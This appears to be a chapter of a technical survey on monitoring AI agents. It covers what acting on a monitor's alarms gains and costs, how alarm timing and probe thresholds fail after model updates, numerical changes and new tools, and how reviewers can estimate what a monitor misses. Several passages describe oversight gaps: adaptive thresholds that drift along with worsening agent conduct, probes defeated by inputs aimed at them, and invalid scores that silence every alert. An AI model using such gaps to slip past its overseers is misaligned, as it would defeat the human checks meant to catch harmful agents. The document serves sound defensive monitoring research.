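Even if a monitor's error rates stay as measured, acting on its alarms can make a system worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained the critic mentioned earlier, a small language model that predicted whether an AI agent would fail its task with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, undoing actions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%, while another agent's rate stayed close to 70%.

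A correct alarm can fail to help because it comes after the harm, or because the response doesn't address the problem, as when an agent retries a task that is too hard for it. Acting on it can also interrupt an agent that would have fixed its own mistake.

### What each response costs

| Response | If the alarm is right | If the alarm is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reply or stop the run | Prevents any harm still to come, but loses the work so far | Denies the user a good reply or a finished task |
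| Abstain from answering | Withholds a wrong answer, but leaves the question open | Withholds a correct answer |
| Retry | Costs a second attempt, which may fail in the same way | Costs a second attempt, which may fail where the first would have succeeded |
| Hand to a stronger monitor | Costs computation and time, and the second monitor may dismiss the alarm | Costs computation and time |
| Hand to a person | Costs review time, and harm may continue during the wait | Costs review time and leaves less for other alarms |

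(Steering is another possible response, but it needs the separate test described earlier.)

The right response to an alarm depends on why the run is going wrong. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) distinguishes three causes of failure in coding agents. If the task is too hard for most models, the agent should stop or ask a person. If the model is weak, a stronger one should take over. A retry makes sense only if the model can do the task and this attempt happened to go wrong.

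In one study, 45% of failures were on tasks that none of seven models solved. The monitors couldn't distinguish the causes of failure. A score based only on how often other models failed the task had an AUROC of 0.92, while monitors that read the agent's transcript reached about 0.62 and didn't measurably improve that score when added to it. An activation probe might do better, but its developer would have to show this.

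Two runs with the same risk of failure can need different responses. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents in a text-based household simulation to the same point and tried three options: continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. Among cases with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. Recalibrating the risk score can't separate these cases, because it doesn't change their order.

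Zhang and colleagues then trained a controller on the outcomes of the different options. On 300 new tasks, it handed over to the stronger model, GPT-5.4, 35% of the time and succeeded on 45% of tasks. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% of the time and succeeded on 37%. The improvement is substantial, but on a scale where success adds 1 and failure subtracts 1, the outcome-trained controller scored only 0.03 higher than immediately quitting every task.

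### Recoveries and disruptions

Suppose a team runs the same tasks with the response off and on. Let π be the share that fail with it off, r the share of those failures that succeed with it on, and b the share of successes that fail with it on. Vasudev and colleagues' formula, in this notation, is

change in success rate = π·r − (1 − π)·b

The response helps only if π exceeds b/(r + b). When an agent usually succeeds, there are more successes the response could disrupt than failures it could fix.

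Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. In their 50-task pilot on the household simulation, the agent failed 89% of the time, with r at 12% and b at 56%. That failure rate was above the break-even rate of 82%, so the pilot correctly predicted a gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, warnings raised success by 2.8 percentage points. But on one pass through 50 tasks, those rates amount to about five recoveries and three disruptions, so a pilot of this size can detect a large drop in success but can't reliably detect a small gain.

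*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the response to an alarm matters by comparing two responses to the same alarm. The monitor stopped coding agents that seemed likely to fail. Both responses started a fresh attempt, but one also offered the agent the code edits from the stopped run, which it could use or ignore. For one model, the reported percentages work out to 194 alarms in 500 runs, of which 114 were right and 80 were wrong.

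| Response | Failures recovered | Successes lost | Change in success rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start again from nothing | 23 of 114 | 22 of 80 | +0.2 points | 18% |
| Start again with the old edits available | 33 of 114 | 7 of 80 | +5.2 points | 44% |

The second response is worth using if solving one more task is worth more than the tokens used in about 8.4 ordinary runs (0.438/0.052). For the first response, the threshold is about 91 runs.

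### Replaying the same robot run

The most direct way to learn what a response achieves is to return to the moment of the alarm and try each option. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated robots. Two models controlled the robots through 1,562 runs, 262 of which failed. The researchers saved the complete state of the robot and its model every 8 or 10 steps, then repeatedly ran the simulation forward from the saved states under different options, producing 128,340 continuations in total.

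One option was to continue. Another was a fixed recovery routine, in which the robot froze, sometimes lowered its arm and released its grip, and pulled back before the model resumed control. The researchers also calculated the loss from stopping the robot and resetting it for a new attempt.

A state counts as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success in the remaining time is at least 50%. The recoverability horizon is the last such state in a run. On the main set of tasks, the model OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 runs. If the robot simply continued, only 14 of those runs had any recoverable state, and the median horizon was step 44 of 220. With the recovery routine, 33 did, and the median horizon was step 64. An alarm at step 55 could therefore be too late if the robot continues but early enough for the recovery routine to work. On two weakened versions of the model, however,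 fewer failures were recoverable with the routine than without it.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues judged whether an alarm is worth acting on by measuring gains and losses in resets, with a typical successful run counted as a tenth of a reset. One simple monitor, which raised an alarm when the robot had stopped making progress, caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, at step 133 on average. Every failed run lasted until the 220-step limit, so stopping at the alarm saved an average of 87 steps, or about 0.09 resets. A false alarm lost about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to reset and start a new attempt, and this cancelled the savings from about 14 detected failures.

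With failures making up 13.7% of runs, the false-alarm rate at which savings and costs balance is

(0.137 × 0.879 × 0.090) / (0.863 × 1.24) ≈ 1.0%

The researchers set the threshold for 5% false alarms, but the actual rate on new runs was 7.25%. Acting on the alarms raised the expected number of resets per completed task from 0.30 to 0.38. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate of about 3% or less for acting on its alarms to reduce resets.

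### Why 61 approvals became none

The researchers repeated the comparison for five monitors, two of which read OpenVLA-OFT's internal activations. They tested each monitor in the conditions where it applied, which gave 15 combinations of monitor and condition. A monitor passed a measure if the 95% confidence interval for its result on that measure was entirely on the favourable side of a reference value.

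| Measure | Combinations approved |
|---|---|
| AUROC over the whole run | 15 of 15 |
| AUROC in an early part of the run | 9 of 15 |
| AUROC before step 100 | 11 of 15 |
| Combined accuracy and speed of detection | 15 of 15 |
| Alarms before the recoverability horizon | 11 of 15 |
| Lower cost than never intervening | 0 of 15 |
| Lower cost than random alarms at the same rate | 5 of 15 |

The first five rows are the detection and timing measures, which together gave 61 approvals out of 75. None of them accounts for what is lost by resetting a robot that would have succeeded. Some also reward a monitor for detecting that a run has lasted a long time. All the failures were timeouts, so a count of steps had an AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers limited the progress monitor to an early part of each run, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

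One of the activation monitors ranked failures well, but its false-alarm rate averaged 26.5% on held-out tasks at a threshold meant to keep that rate at 5%.

If the response to an alarm usually does harm, a monitor can beat random alarms by interrupting at slightly better moments and still leave the system worse off than if it had done nothing. Even with its scores deliberately reversed, the progress monitor beat random alarms in all four conditions. A simple clock that stopped OpenVLA-OFT's runs at step 168 was worse than never intervening by only 0.004 resets, compared with 0.084 for the progress monitor.

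The 0 of 15 result applies to stopping and resetting. Sending the same alarms to the recovery routine reduced the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but on the main tasks no monitor was clearly better than doing nothing. On the weakened models, which failed more often, the activation monitors lowered costs in three of six evaluations. The 15 combinations also overlap, so they aren't independent experiments.

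The figures for how much work a reset takes probably don't apply to language models. Restarting a chatbot's reply takes some computation, but nobody has to put objects back on a table. If resets took no work and only steps counted, the same formula and data would give the progress monitor a break-even false-alarm rate of about 15%, so its actual rate of 7.25% would be acceptable. But resetting an agent may be impossible after it has sent an email or deleted a file.

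The benefit also differs, because stopping these robots saved time on runs that were going to fail anyway, while stopping an agent that is stealing data could prevent a much larger loss. The robots also weren't trying to avoid detection. The method of testing a monitor together with the response it triggers still applies.

### Which alarms come in time

Timing measures also need a random control. In the OpenVLA-OFT conditions, even a random alarm would come after the horizon in about 73% of recoverable failures, so a high share of late alarms doesn't by itself show that a monitor is slow.

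*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing of warnings in language models, using replies that fall into a repetitive loop and continue until they reach the length limit. The onset is the first token of the first loop, and the warning window is the 256 tokens before it. A language model marked the onsets, and people checked them in the test replies.

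The researchers trained linear probes to raise an alarm early by labelling every token as positive starting 256 tokens before a loop began. They set thresholds so that at most 5% of healthy validation replies raised an alarm. The probes caught at least 99% of the loops, but many alarms came late.

| Model | Looping replies | First alarm before onset | Same figure for random alarms | Median first alarm |
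|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 116 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before onset |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 284 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before onset |
| Mistral-7B | 315 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after onset |

(The percentages count only looping replies that raised an alarm.)

The probes gave real early warning on two of the models. Training extra weights in the layers below the probe raised the share of early alarms to 72% on Apertus and 39% on Mistral, but this requires a second pass through those layers. On prompts from sources not used in training, the ordinary probes' share of early alarms fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral, although they still caught almost every loop.

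AUROC would not have revealed any of this. A rule that fired only when a reply reached the length limit had an AUROC of about 0.999 on every model but never gave advance warning.

De Negri and colleagues didn't test a response to the alarm, and whether an alarm is too late depends on the response. Mistral's loops ran for a median of about 3,700 tokens, so stopping a loop of that length 108 tokens after it began would still avoid roughly 97% of it. If the failure were a set of dangerous instructions, those 108 tokens might already contain the harmful part.

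### The value of an alarm

Suppose a share π of runs is bad. The monitor detects a share d of these, and a share t of the detections comes early enough for the response to work. If each timely response brings a benefit G, the average benefit per run is π·d·t·G. Harmless runs make up 1 − π of the total, and a share f of them raises a false alarm at a cost of H each. If M is the cost of monitoring a run, the net value per run is

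V = π·d·t·G − (1 − π)·f·H − M

G is the benefit of the response minus its drawbacks. The formula assumes that late responses bring no benefit. Setting V to zero and leaving out M gives the break-even calculation used for the robots.

In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 agent runs would cause harm. A probe flags 80% of the harmful runs and 1% of the harmless ones, so it raises 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones. One ordinary completed run is worth one unit of value, and running the probe uses negligible resources.

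One response is to stop the run at once. If 75% of the detections come in time, this prevents harm in 60 runs and loses 999 good ones, for a total value of 60G − 999.

The other response is to send the alarm to a stronger monitor while the agent keeps working. Suppose this monitor confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones, and each check uses resources worth a tenth of a run. Suppose also that, because of the delay, only half of the confirmations of correct alarms come in time to prevent harm. This response then prevents harm in 36 runs, wrongly stops 50 and uses resources worth 108 runs on checks, so its total value is 36G − 158.

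| Benefit of one timely stop, in ordinary runs | Stop at once | Check while the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 201 | 562 |
| 35 | 1,101 | 1,102 |
| 100 | 5,001 | 3,442 |

For moderate harms, the check is better because it saves most of the good runs. For severe harms, stopping at once is better because speed matters more, even though nearly 1,000 runs would be stopped wrongly. Pausing the agent during the check would prevent harm in 54 runs instead of 36, but would add a delay after every alarm.

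### A trial with the response on and off

A team would have to measure the values that the invented example assumes. If the team can restore the agent's exact state, it should branch each run at the alarm and compare the outcomes with and without the response. Language models often sample their output at random, so two branches can differ even if neither includes the response. The team should therefore also compare pairs of branches without the response, or it will mistake some chance differences for recoveries and disruptions.

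Where exact replay is impossible, the team can randomise the response. The monitor watches every run, and when an alarm fires, a random draw decides whether the response follows. This needs fewer runs than randomly assigning every run to a group at the start, because the response can't affect runs without an alarm. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, offering the old edits raised success among runs with an alarm from 41% to 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large, a trial that randomises at the alarm would need about 430 runs with an alarm, or 1,100 runs in total. A trial that randomises whole runs would need about 2,500. These figures assume the runs are independent.

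Comparing runs of the same model on the same task also keeps differences in task difficulty from affecting the result. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses this comparison to test monitors, and it works equally well for testing responses to alarms.

The trial also needs a group with random alarms, matched to the real ones in frequency and timing within the run. If the response helps just as much after random alarms, the monitor adds nothing. Vasudev and colleagues matched their random alarms only on frequency. Their agent answered 57% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without interventions, 51% with interventions triggered by the monitor, and 49% with random ones. Intervening itself evidently caused most of the drop. With only 100 questions, the two-point difference between the monitor and random alarms could easily be due to chance.

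If responding to an alarm uses extra computation, a comparison group should get the same amount without the monitor. Shi and Assunção give an example with two models that independently solve 70% and 60% of tasks. Trying the weaker model when the stronger one fails raises the success rate from 70% to 88%, but running the stronger model a second time raises it to 91%, so the gain doesn't show that switching models helps.

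Before the trial, the team should choose a main outcome that matters to users, not how often an alarm led to action. Hospitals have already run trials of this kind. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised 2,208 patients with acute kidney injury to usual care or to an alert combined with a set of recommended treatments. The alert led to more diagnoses and more treatment, but patients' kidney function did not improve. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies and found that such alerts were not linked to lower mortality but were linked to a lower risk of the injury getting worse. An alarm's apparent value can therefore depend on which outcome the team measures.

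For serious misconduct, a team can't leave the response off in production, so it can run the no-response part of the trial in an isolated environment with simulated targets. On live traffic, it can compare two protective responses, such as stopping the agent at once and pausing it for a check.

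## Keeping the evidence valid after launch

A trial shows whether a monitor and the response to its alarms helped under the traffic, software and model in use at the time. All of these change after launch. Even if its weights and threshold stay the same, anything that changes the activations can change when the probe raises an alarm.

| Change | How the failure can show | Test to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
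| New kinds of input | The alarm rate moves, or reviewers find misses of an unfamiliar kind | Both error rates at the current threshold, on labelled cases of the new kind |
| New tools | Alarms cluster on steps that use the new tool, or never occur there | The same test on steps that use the tool, counted separately |
| New numerical settings | The same text gets different verdicts on different servers | Agreement between verdicts on identical text under the old and new settings |
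| Updated model | Harmless prompts suddenly raise many more alarms, or fewer | Stored harmless and harmful prompts, scored through the new model |

A jump in false alarms is easier to notice than a drop in alarms, because users and reviewers complain about false alarms, while a drop can be mistaken for good news.

### New inputs and new tools

Gemini's averaging probes missed nearly every attack in long prompts, and two AgentDojo monitors exceeded their false-alarm limit on new user tasks. In both cases, the inputs differed from the data developers had used to build or calibrate the probes.

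Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, changed the tools and the data format together. They trained a probe on NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling data to predict, from sparse-autoencoder features just before an agent acts, whether the next step needs a tool, such as a search. If the probe predicts that a tool is needed and the agent doesn't call one, the monitor can warn of a missed call.

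On 760 held-out episodes from the same source, an agent running on GPT-OSS 20B missed 343 tool calls it should have made. The probe flagged 75.5% of them, but it also wrongly predicted a need for a tool on 23% of the held-out steps that required none.

The researchers then applied their probes, without retraining them or changing the threshold, to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark with different tools. The predictions matched the benchmark's labels on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 75.3% and 71.4% on the familiar data. The probes therefore appear to have improved.

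The mix of steps can explain this. About half of the Nemotron steps needed a tool, compared with about 88% of the BFCL steps. The 88% is inferred from GPT-OSS's published accuracy, which was 89.2% on steps that needed a tool, 43.7% on steps that didn't, and 83.6% overall. A monitor that always predicted a need would therefore match the BFCL labels about 88% of the time, as often as the GPT-OSS probe and more often than the Gemma one. The study doesn't report what share of missed calls the probe flagged on BFCL, so the 75.5% can't be compared directly with a BFCL result.

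A second probe, which rated the next tool action as low, medium or high risk, did worse. Its agreement with the labels fell from 90.3% to 46.6% for GPT-OSS and from 88.5% to 43.7% for Gemma. In one trading episode, it rated all five actions high-risk, including a request for account information. The researchers had to map BFCL's tools onto their own risk levels, so some of the disagreement may come from the labels.

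The agent's behaviour changed too. GPT-OSS missed 34.2% of needed calls on the Nemotron episodes but only 10.8% on BFCL. In the steps that needed no call, it made one 7.7% of the time on Nemotron and 56.3% on BFCL. So even if a probe's error rates stayed the same, the share of its alarms that were genuine would change.

Tatsat and Shater conclude that thresholds need recalibrating for new tools. Testers should measure error rates separately for each new tool, because overall rates can hide a serious problem. If a new tool accounts for 2% of steps and has a false-alarm rate of 30%, compared with 1% everywhere else, the overall rate is still only about 1.6%.

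Inputs or training aimed at a probe can defeat it, so results on ordinary data do not cover that case.

### New numerical settings

Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server often processes several requests together, and the number of requests (the batch size) can change the order of its additions. Rounding also depends on the number format. Float16 and bfloat16 use 16 bits per number and round more coarsely than float32, which uses 32.

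In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on 768 probes for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Some probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the others classified text messages as spam or ordinary. Khatri trained probes at four depths to read either the last token of the prompt or the 5th, 10th or 20th token of the reply, and ran the models in all three formats with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16.

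In bfloat16, changing only the batch size moved a typical prompt activation by 0.5–1.3% of its length. A shift this small rarely matters. In the first worked example, moving any of the nine activations by 1% of its length would change its score by at most about 0.05, and all nine scores are more than 0.4 from the threshold.

Khatri found that when the monitor judged prompts, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points and 0.076% of verdicts flipped, about one in 1,300. Verdicts on replies flipped more often because the replies themselves changed. A model picks each token from more than 100,000 candidates, and the top two are often nearly tied. A rounding difference can then change one token, and everything after it may differ. In bfloat16, runs with different batch sizes had diverged by the 20th token in 25% of cases.

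| Token the probe reads | All verdicts that flipped | Where the replies matched | Where the replies differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th of the reply | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th of the reply | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th of the reply | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The correlation between the scores from two runs fell from 1.000 at the prompt to 0.961 at the 20th token. Khatri concludes that examples near the threshold account for most of the flips, but counts flips only across all test examples, not separately for those near the threshold. The conclusion is plausible, since AUROC changed by at most 0.0005 and flips in the two directions were about equally common. But when the replies differ, a score may change by much more than rounding alone could cause.

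At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts flipped, but accuracy changed by an average of only 0.31 points because new mistakes and new correct answers mostly cancelled out. The team should therefore repeat a case-by-case comparison of verdicts, first scoring the same stored text under both settings, then letting the model write new replies under each to see how many more verdicts flip when the text also changes. In float32, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts, so that format is useful for reproducing a disputed alarm.

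These rates may underestimate those for safety monitors. Khatri expects more flips on harder tasks with thresholds set for few false alarms, and production servers use larger batches.

One setting failed completely because Gemma's activations were too large for float16, and most of the stored values became "not a number", the code for an invalid result. In standard floating-point arithmetic, a comparison such as "score above threshold" is false when the score is invalid, so a monitor that doesn't check for invalid scores would raise no alerts on any input.

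### An updated model

Updates change the model's weights, so they can move activations much further than rounding does. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained four kinds of probe on two small models, froze the probes, then changed the models in up to 12 ways. The changes included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

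Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training sample. Probe AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of combinations after quantization, 43% after LoRA fine-tuning, and 54%, the highest share, after fine-tuning a quantized model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning models to refuse made probes much worse, while quantization alone did not.

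The damage depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of combinations for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from similar safe ones. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the models usually still represented the information, but in a different direction.

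As the first worked example showed, scores can shift enough to make a threshold unreliable without changing the AUROC. Shire and Kim (2026) tested this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, using 16 pairs of public models, each pair an older version and its successor. They trained a probe on the older model, set its threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, and applied both unchanged to the newer model. They also tested two of the pairs on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests. In each test, they trained five probes and used 1,000 different splits of the harmless prompts into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

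The threshold counted as failing if the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell to half or less. The rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests. In the second nine, it at least doubled in two and fell to half or less in one. The two groups differ in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of update is safer.

In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 tests, and Duan's AUROC criteria would have flagged none of them.

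Most of the change came from changes in the average and spread of harmless prompts' scores. If these scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. An update that raises every score by one standard deviation leaves the threshold 1.33 standard deviations above the new average, so 9.2% of harmless prompts raise an alarm.

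Shire and Kim used this to build a check that needs no new labels. It runs stored harmless prompts through the new model, scores them, and estimates the false-alarm rate from the average and spread of the scores. Across the layers they tested in the first group, the check flagged 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved and cleared 89.8% of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged 1.9% of the cases with a doubled or halved rate. A general test for any change in the scores flagged more of those cases than the new check did, but cleared only 54.3% of the others.

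The repair is also simple. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests of the first group. If those prompts are numerous enough and represent deployment traffic, the order-statistic rule can guarantee the new threshold too. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which the repair worked only with prompts from the population used to validate the original threshold.

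Duan recommends a different repair, which uses unlabelled text to map the new model's activations back to the old ones. It worked in all 111 cases that needed it, but Duan judged success by AUROC. When Shire and Kim tried this kind of mapping, AUROC held up, but one version left the false-alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test. A team that realigns activations therefore still has to reset the threshold.

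The team also has to rerun its labelled harmful cases, because it can't use harmless prompts to measure how many harmful ones the monitor now misses. In Duan's tests, high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC but 11.7 percentage points in detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. Researchers normally choose a new threshold each time they measure detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, so resetting the threshold probably wouldn't recover this loss, and the probe would need realigning or retraining.

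After an update, the team also has to repeat any necessity check or steering correction it relies on. The trial of the response is out of date too, because the new model may recover from interruptions more or less often than the old one.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Resetting a threshold by hand takes time, and the operator may not know that anything has changed. An adaptive threshold moves up after an alarm and down after a quiet case, which holds the alarm rate near a target. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analysed a simple version:

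new q = q + η(e − α)

Here q is the threshold, α is the target alarm rate, e is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α = 10% and η = 0.05, a case that raises an alarm increases the threshold by 0.045, and a case without one lowers it by 0.005. These adjustments cancel out when one case in ten raises an alarm.

Adding up the adjustments over any period shows that each alarm beyond the target number raises the threshold by η. If all scores suddenly rise by δ and stay there, the threshold eventually settles δ higher, so

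extra alarms in total ≈ δ/η

to within one alarm. If scores instead rise steadily by c per case, the threshold has to climb by c per case to keep up, which requires

alarm rate = α + c/η

This holds for c below η(1 − α). If scores rise faster than that, the threshold falls behind and eventually every case raises an alarm.

The table applies both formulas with α = 10% and η = 0.05. Scores are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations, and the fixed threshold starts with the same 10% alarm rate.

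| Change in all scores | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise of 1 | The alarm rate jumps to 39% and stays there | About 20 extra alarms, then back to 10% |
| Sudden fall of 1 | The alarm rate drops to 1.1% and stays there | About 20 fewer alarms, then back to 10% |
| Steady rise of 0.002 per case for 4,000 cases | The alarm rate climbs to almost 100%, with about 3,300 alarms in total | The alarm rate stays near 14%, with about 560 alarms in total |

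If a harmless update caused these changes, the adaptive threshold is clearly better. But if the scores rose because an agent's conduct was steadily worsening, the threshold would rise with them. By the end of the slow drift, scores have risen by eight standard deviations, and the monitor still passes about 86% of cases. The adaptive threshold uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one.

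An operator could still notice a drift this fast. Atarmla shows that the alarm rate under this rule varies less than it would if alarms were independent, because each alarm makes the next one slightly less likely. Over 800 cases, the standard deviation of the alarm rate is 0.4 percentage points, so a rate of 14% would be easy to notice. A drift ten times slower would produce a rate of 10.4%, which is hard to distinguish from chance over the same period.

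No rule that uses only the scores can fully solve this. Suppose a monitor has to tolerate harmless drifts of up to v per case in either direction. A harmful rise of 2v per case during a harmless fall of v gives the same scores as a harmless rise of v, so the monitor must treat the two alike. This is a worst case, and Atarmla's experiments use simulated scores, but it is a good reason to record the threshold along with the alarm rate. In the slow-drift example, the threshold climbs by almost eight standard deviations. A team can limit how far the threshold may move before a person has to examine the cases it now lets through.

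### Learning from outcomes

The robot monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* uses whether each run succeeded, as well as scores. After each run, it refits its last layer with that outcome to predict failure better. It changes its threshold only after successful runs, because only those can have false alarms. The threshold changes follow Atarmla's rule, with the run's highest score and a target of 10%.

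In simulation, a robot monitor that learns its threshold from successful runs had a false-alarm rate between 8.2% and 8.9% across six sets of tasks. When the lighting and the objects changed together, the rate rose to 19–37%, compared with 14–28% for the same monitor without learning. The robot failed in 45–78% of runs under those conditions, so the monitor had few successful runs to learn from.

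The outcomes matter because alarms on failed runs can push the threshold up. In another test, the researchers let every run move the threshold. False alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures, compared with 94% when only successes moved the threshold. An operator who looked only at the false-alarm rate would have preferred the worse monitor.

Learning also improved the ranking on recorded runs of real robots after a switch to a new task or a new version of the robot's control model. The average AUROC was 0.656, compared with 0.536 for the frozen monitor. Before any switch, learning made the ranking worse (0.56 compared with 0.62).

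Few language-model monitors could use this method directly. An operator can see whether a robot completed its task, but a chatbot's operator rarely learns whether a conversation that the monitor passed was harmful. When an alarm stops a run, the operator also can't see how the run would have ended.

### Finding what the monitor missed

Without outcome data, an operator has only the alarms as evidence, and they don't show how much misconduct the monitor missed. Suppose a monitor raises 10,000 alarms in a million cases, and reviewers confirm 80 of them. Those figures would be the same whether the other 990,000 cases contained no misconduct, in which case the monitor caught every bad case, or 720 bad cases, in which case it caught a tenth.

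To learn about misses, the team has to review a random sample of the cases that passed. The formula for the minimum number of calibration cases also gives the number of reviews. To show with 95% confidence that the share of bad cases in the sampled traffic is below m, the team needs

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − m)

reviews without a single find, or roughly 3/m. A plan that allows for one find takes more reviews, and the team has to choose the plan before it starts.

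| Limit on the share of passed cases that are bad | Reviews, if none may be bad | Reviews, if one may be bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

At 24 reviews per shift, 2,995 reviews take about 125 shifts. That many reviews are enough to support the 0.1% limit only if reviewers recognise every bad case. If they recognise only 80%, about 3,740 reviews are needed.

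When misconduct is rare, a monitor can have a poor detection rate even if few of the cases it passes are bad. In the example above, if 0.1% of the passed cases were bad, the monitor would have missed about 990 bad cases and caught 80. To show that the monitor catches more than 80% of bad cases, the team has to rule out 20 or more misses among the 990,000 passed cases. If there were 20, a random sample of a fraction f would contain none of them with probability about (1 − f)²⁰, which falls to 5% when f is 13.9%. The team would therefore have to review about 138,000 cases and find no misses. A 5% sample, the share OpenAI reviews, could at best rule out 59 or more misses.

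Testing the monitor on known bad cases takes far less work. If it catches 14 out of 14 independent cases, the team can be 95% confident that it detects more than 80% of similar cases, since 0.8¹⁴ is 4.4%. But the test covers only the kinds of misconduct the team thought to include, whereas random review can turn up others. A sensible plan is to rerun the known cases after every change in the first table and run a small random review continuously, because what users ask can change without notice.

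Reviewers can also look more closely at cases that scored just below the threshold, where misses are often most common. They must still include some of the lowest-scoring cases in the sample, because a probe may give a low score to an unfamiliar kind of misconduct. The team should record the model version, numerical settings and threshold with each reviewed case. Reviews from before an update are weak evidence of what the monitor misses afterward, so pooling them with later reviews could make a recent failure look rare.
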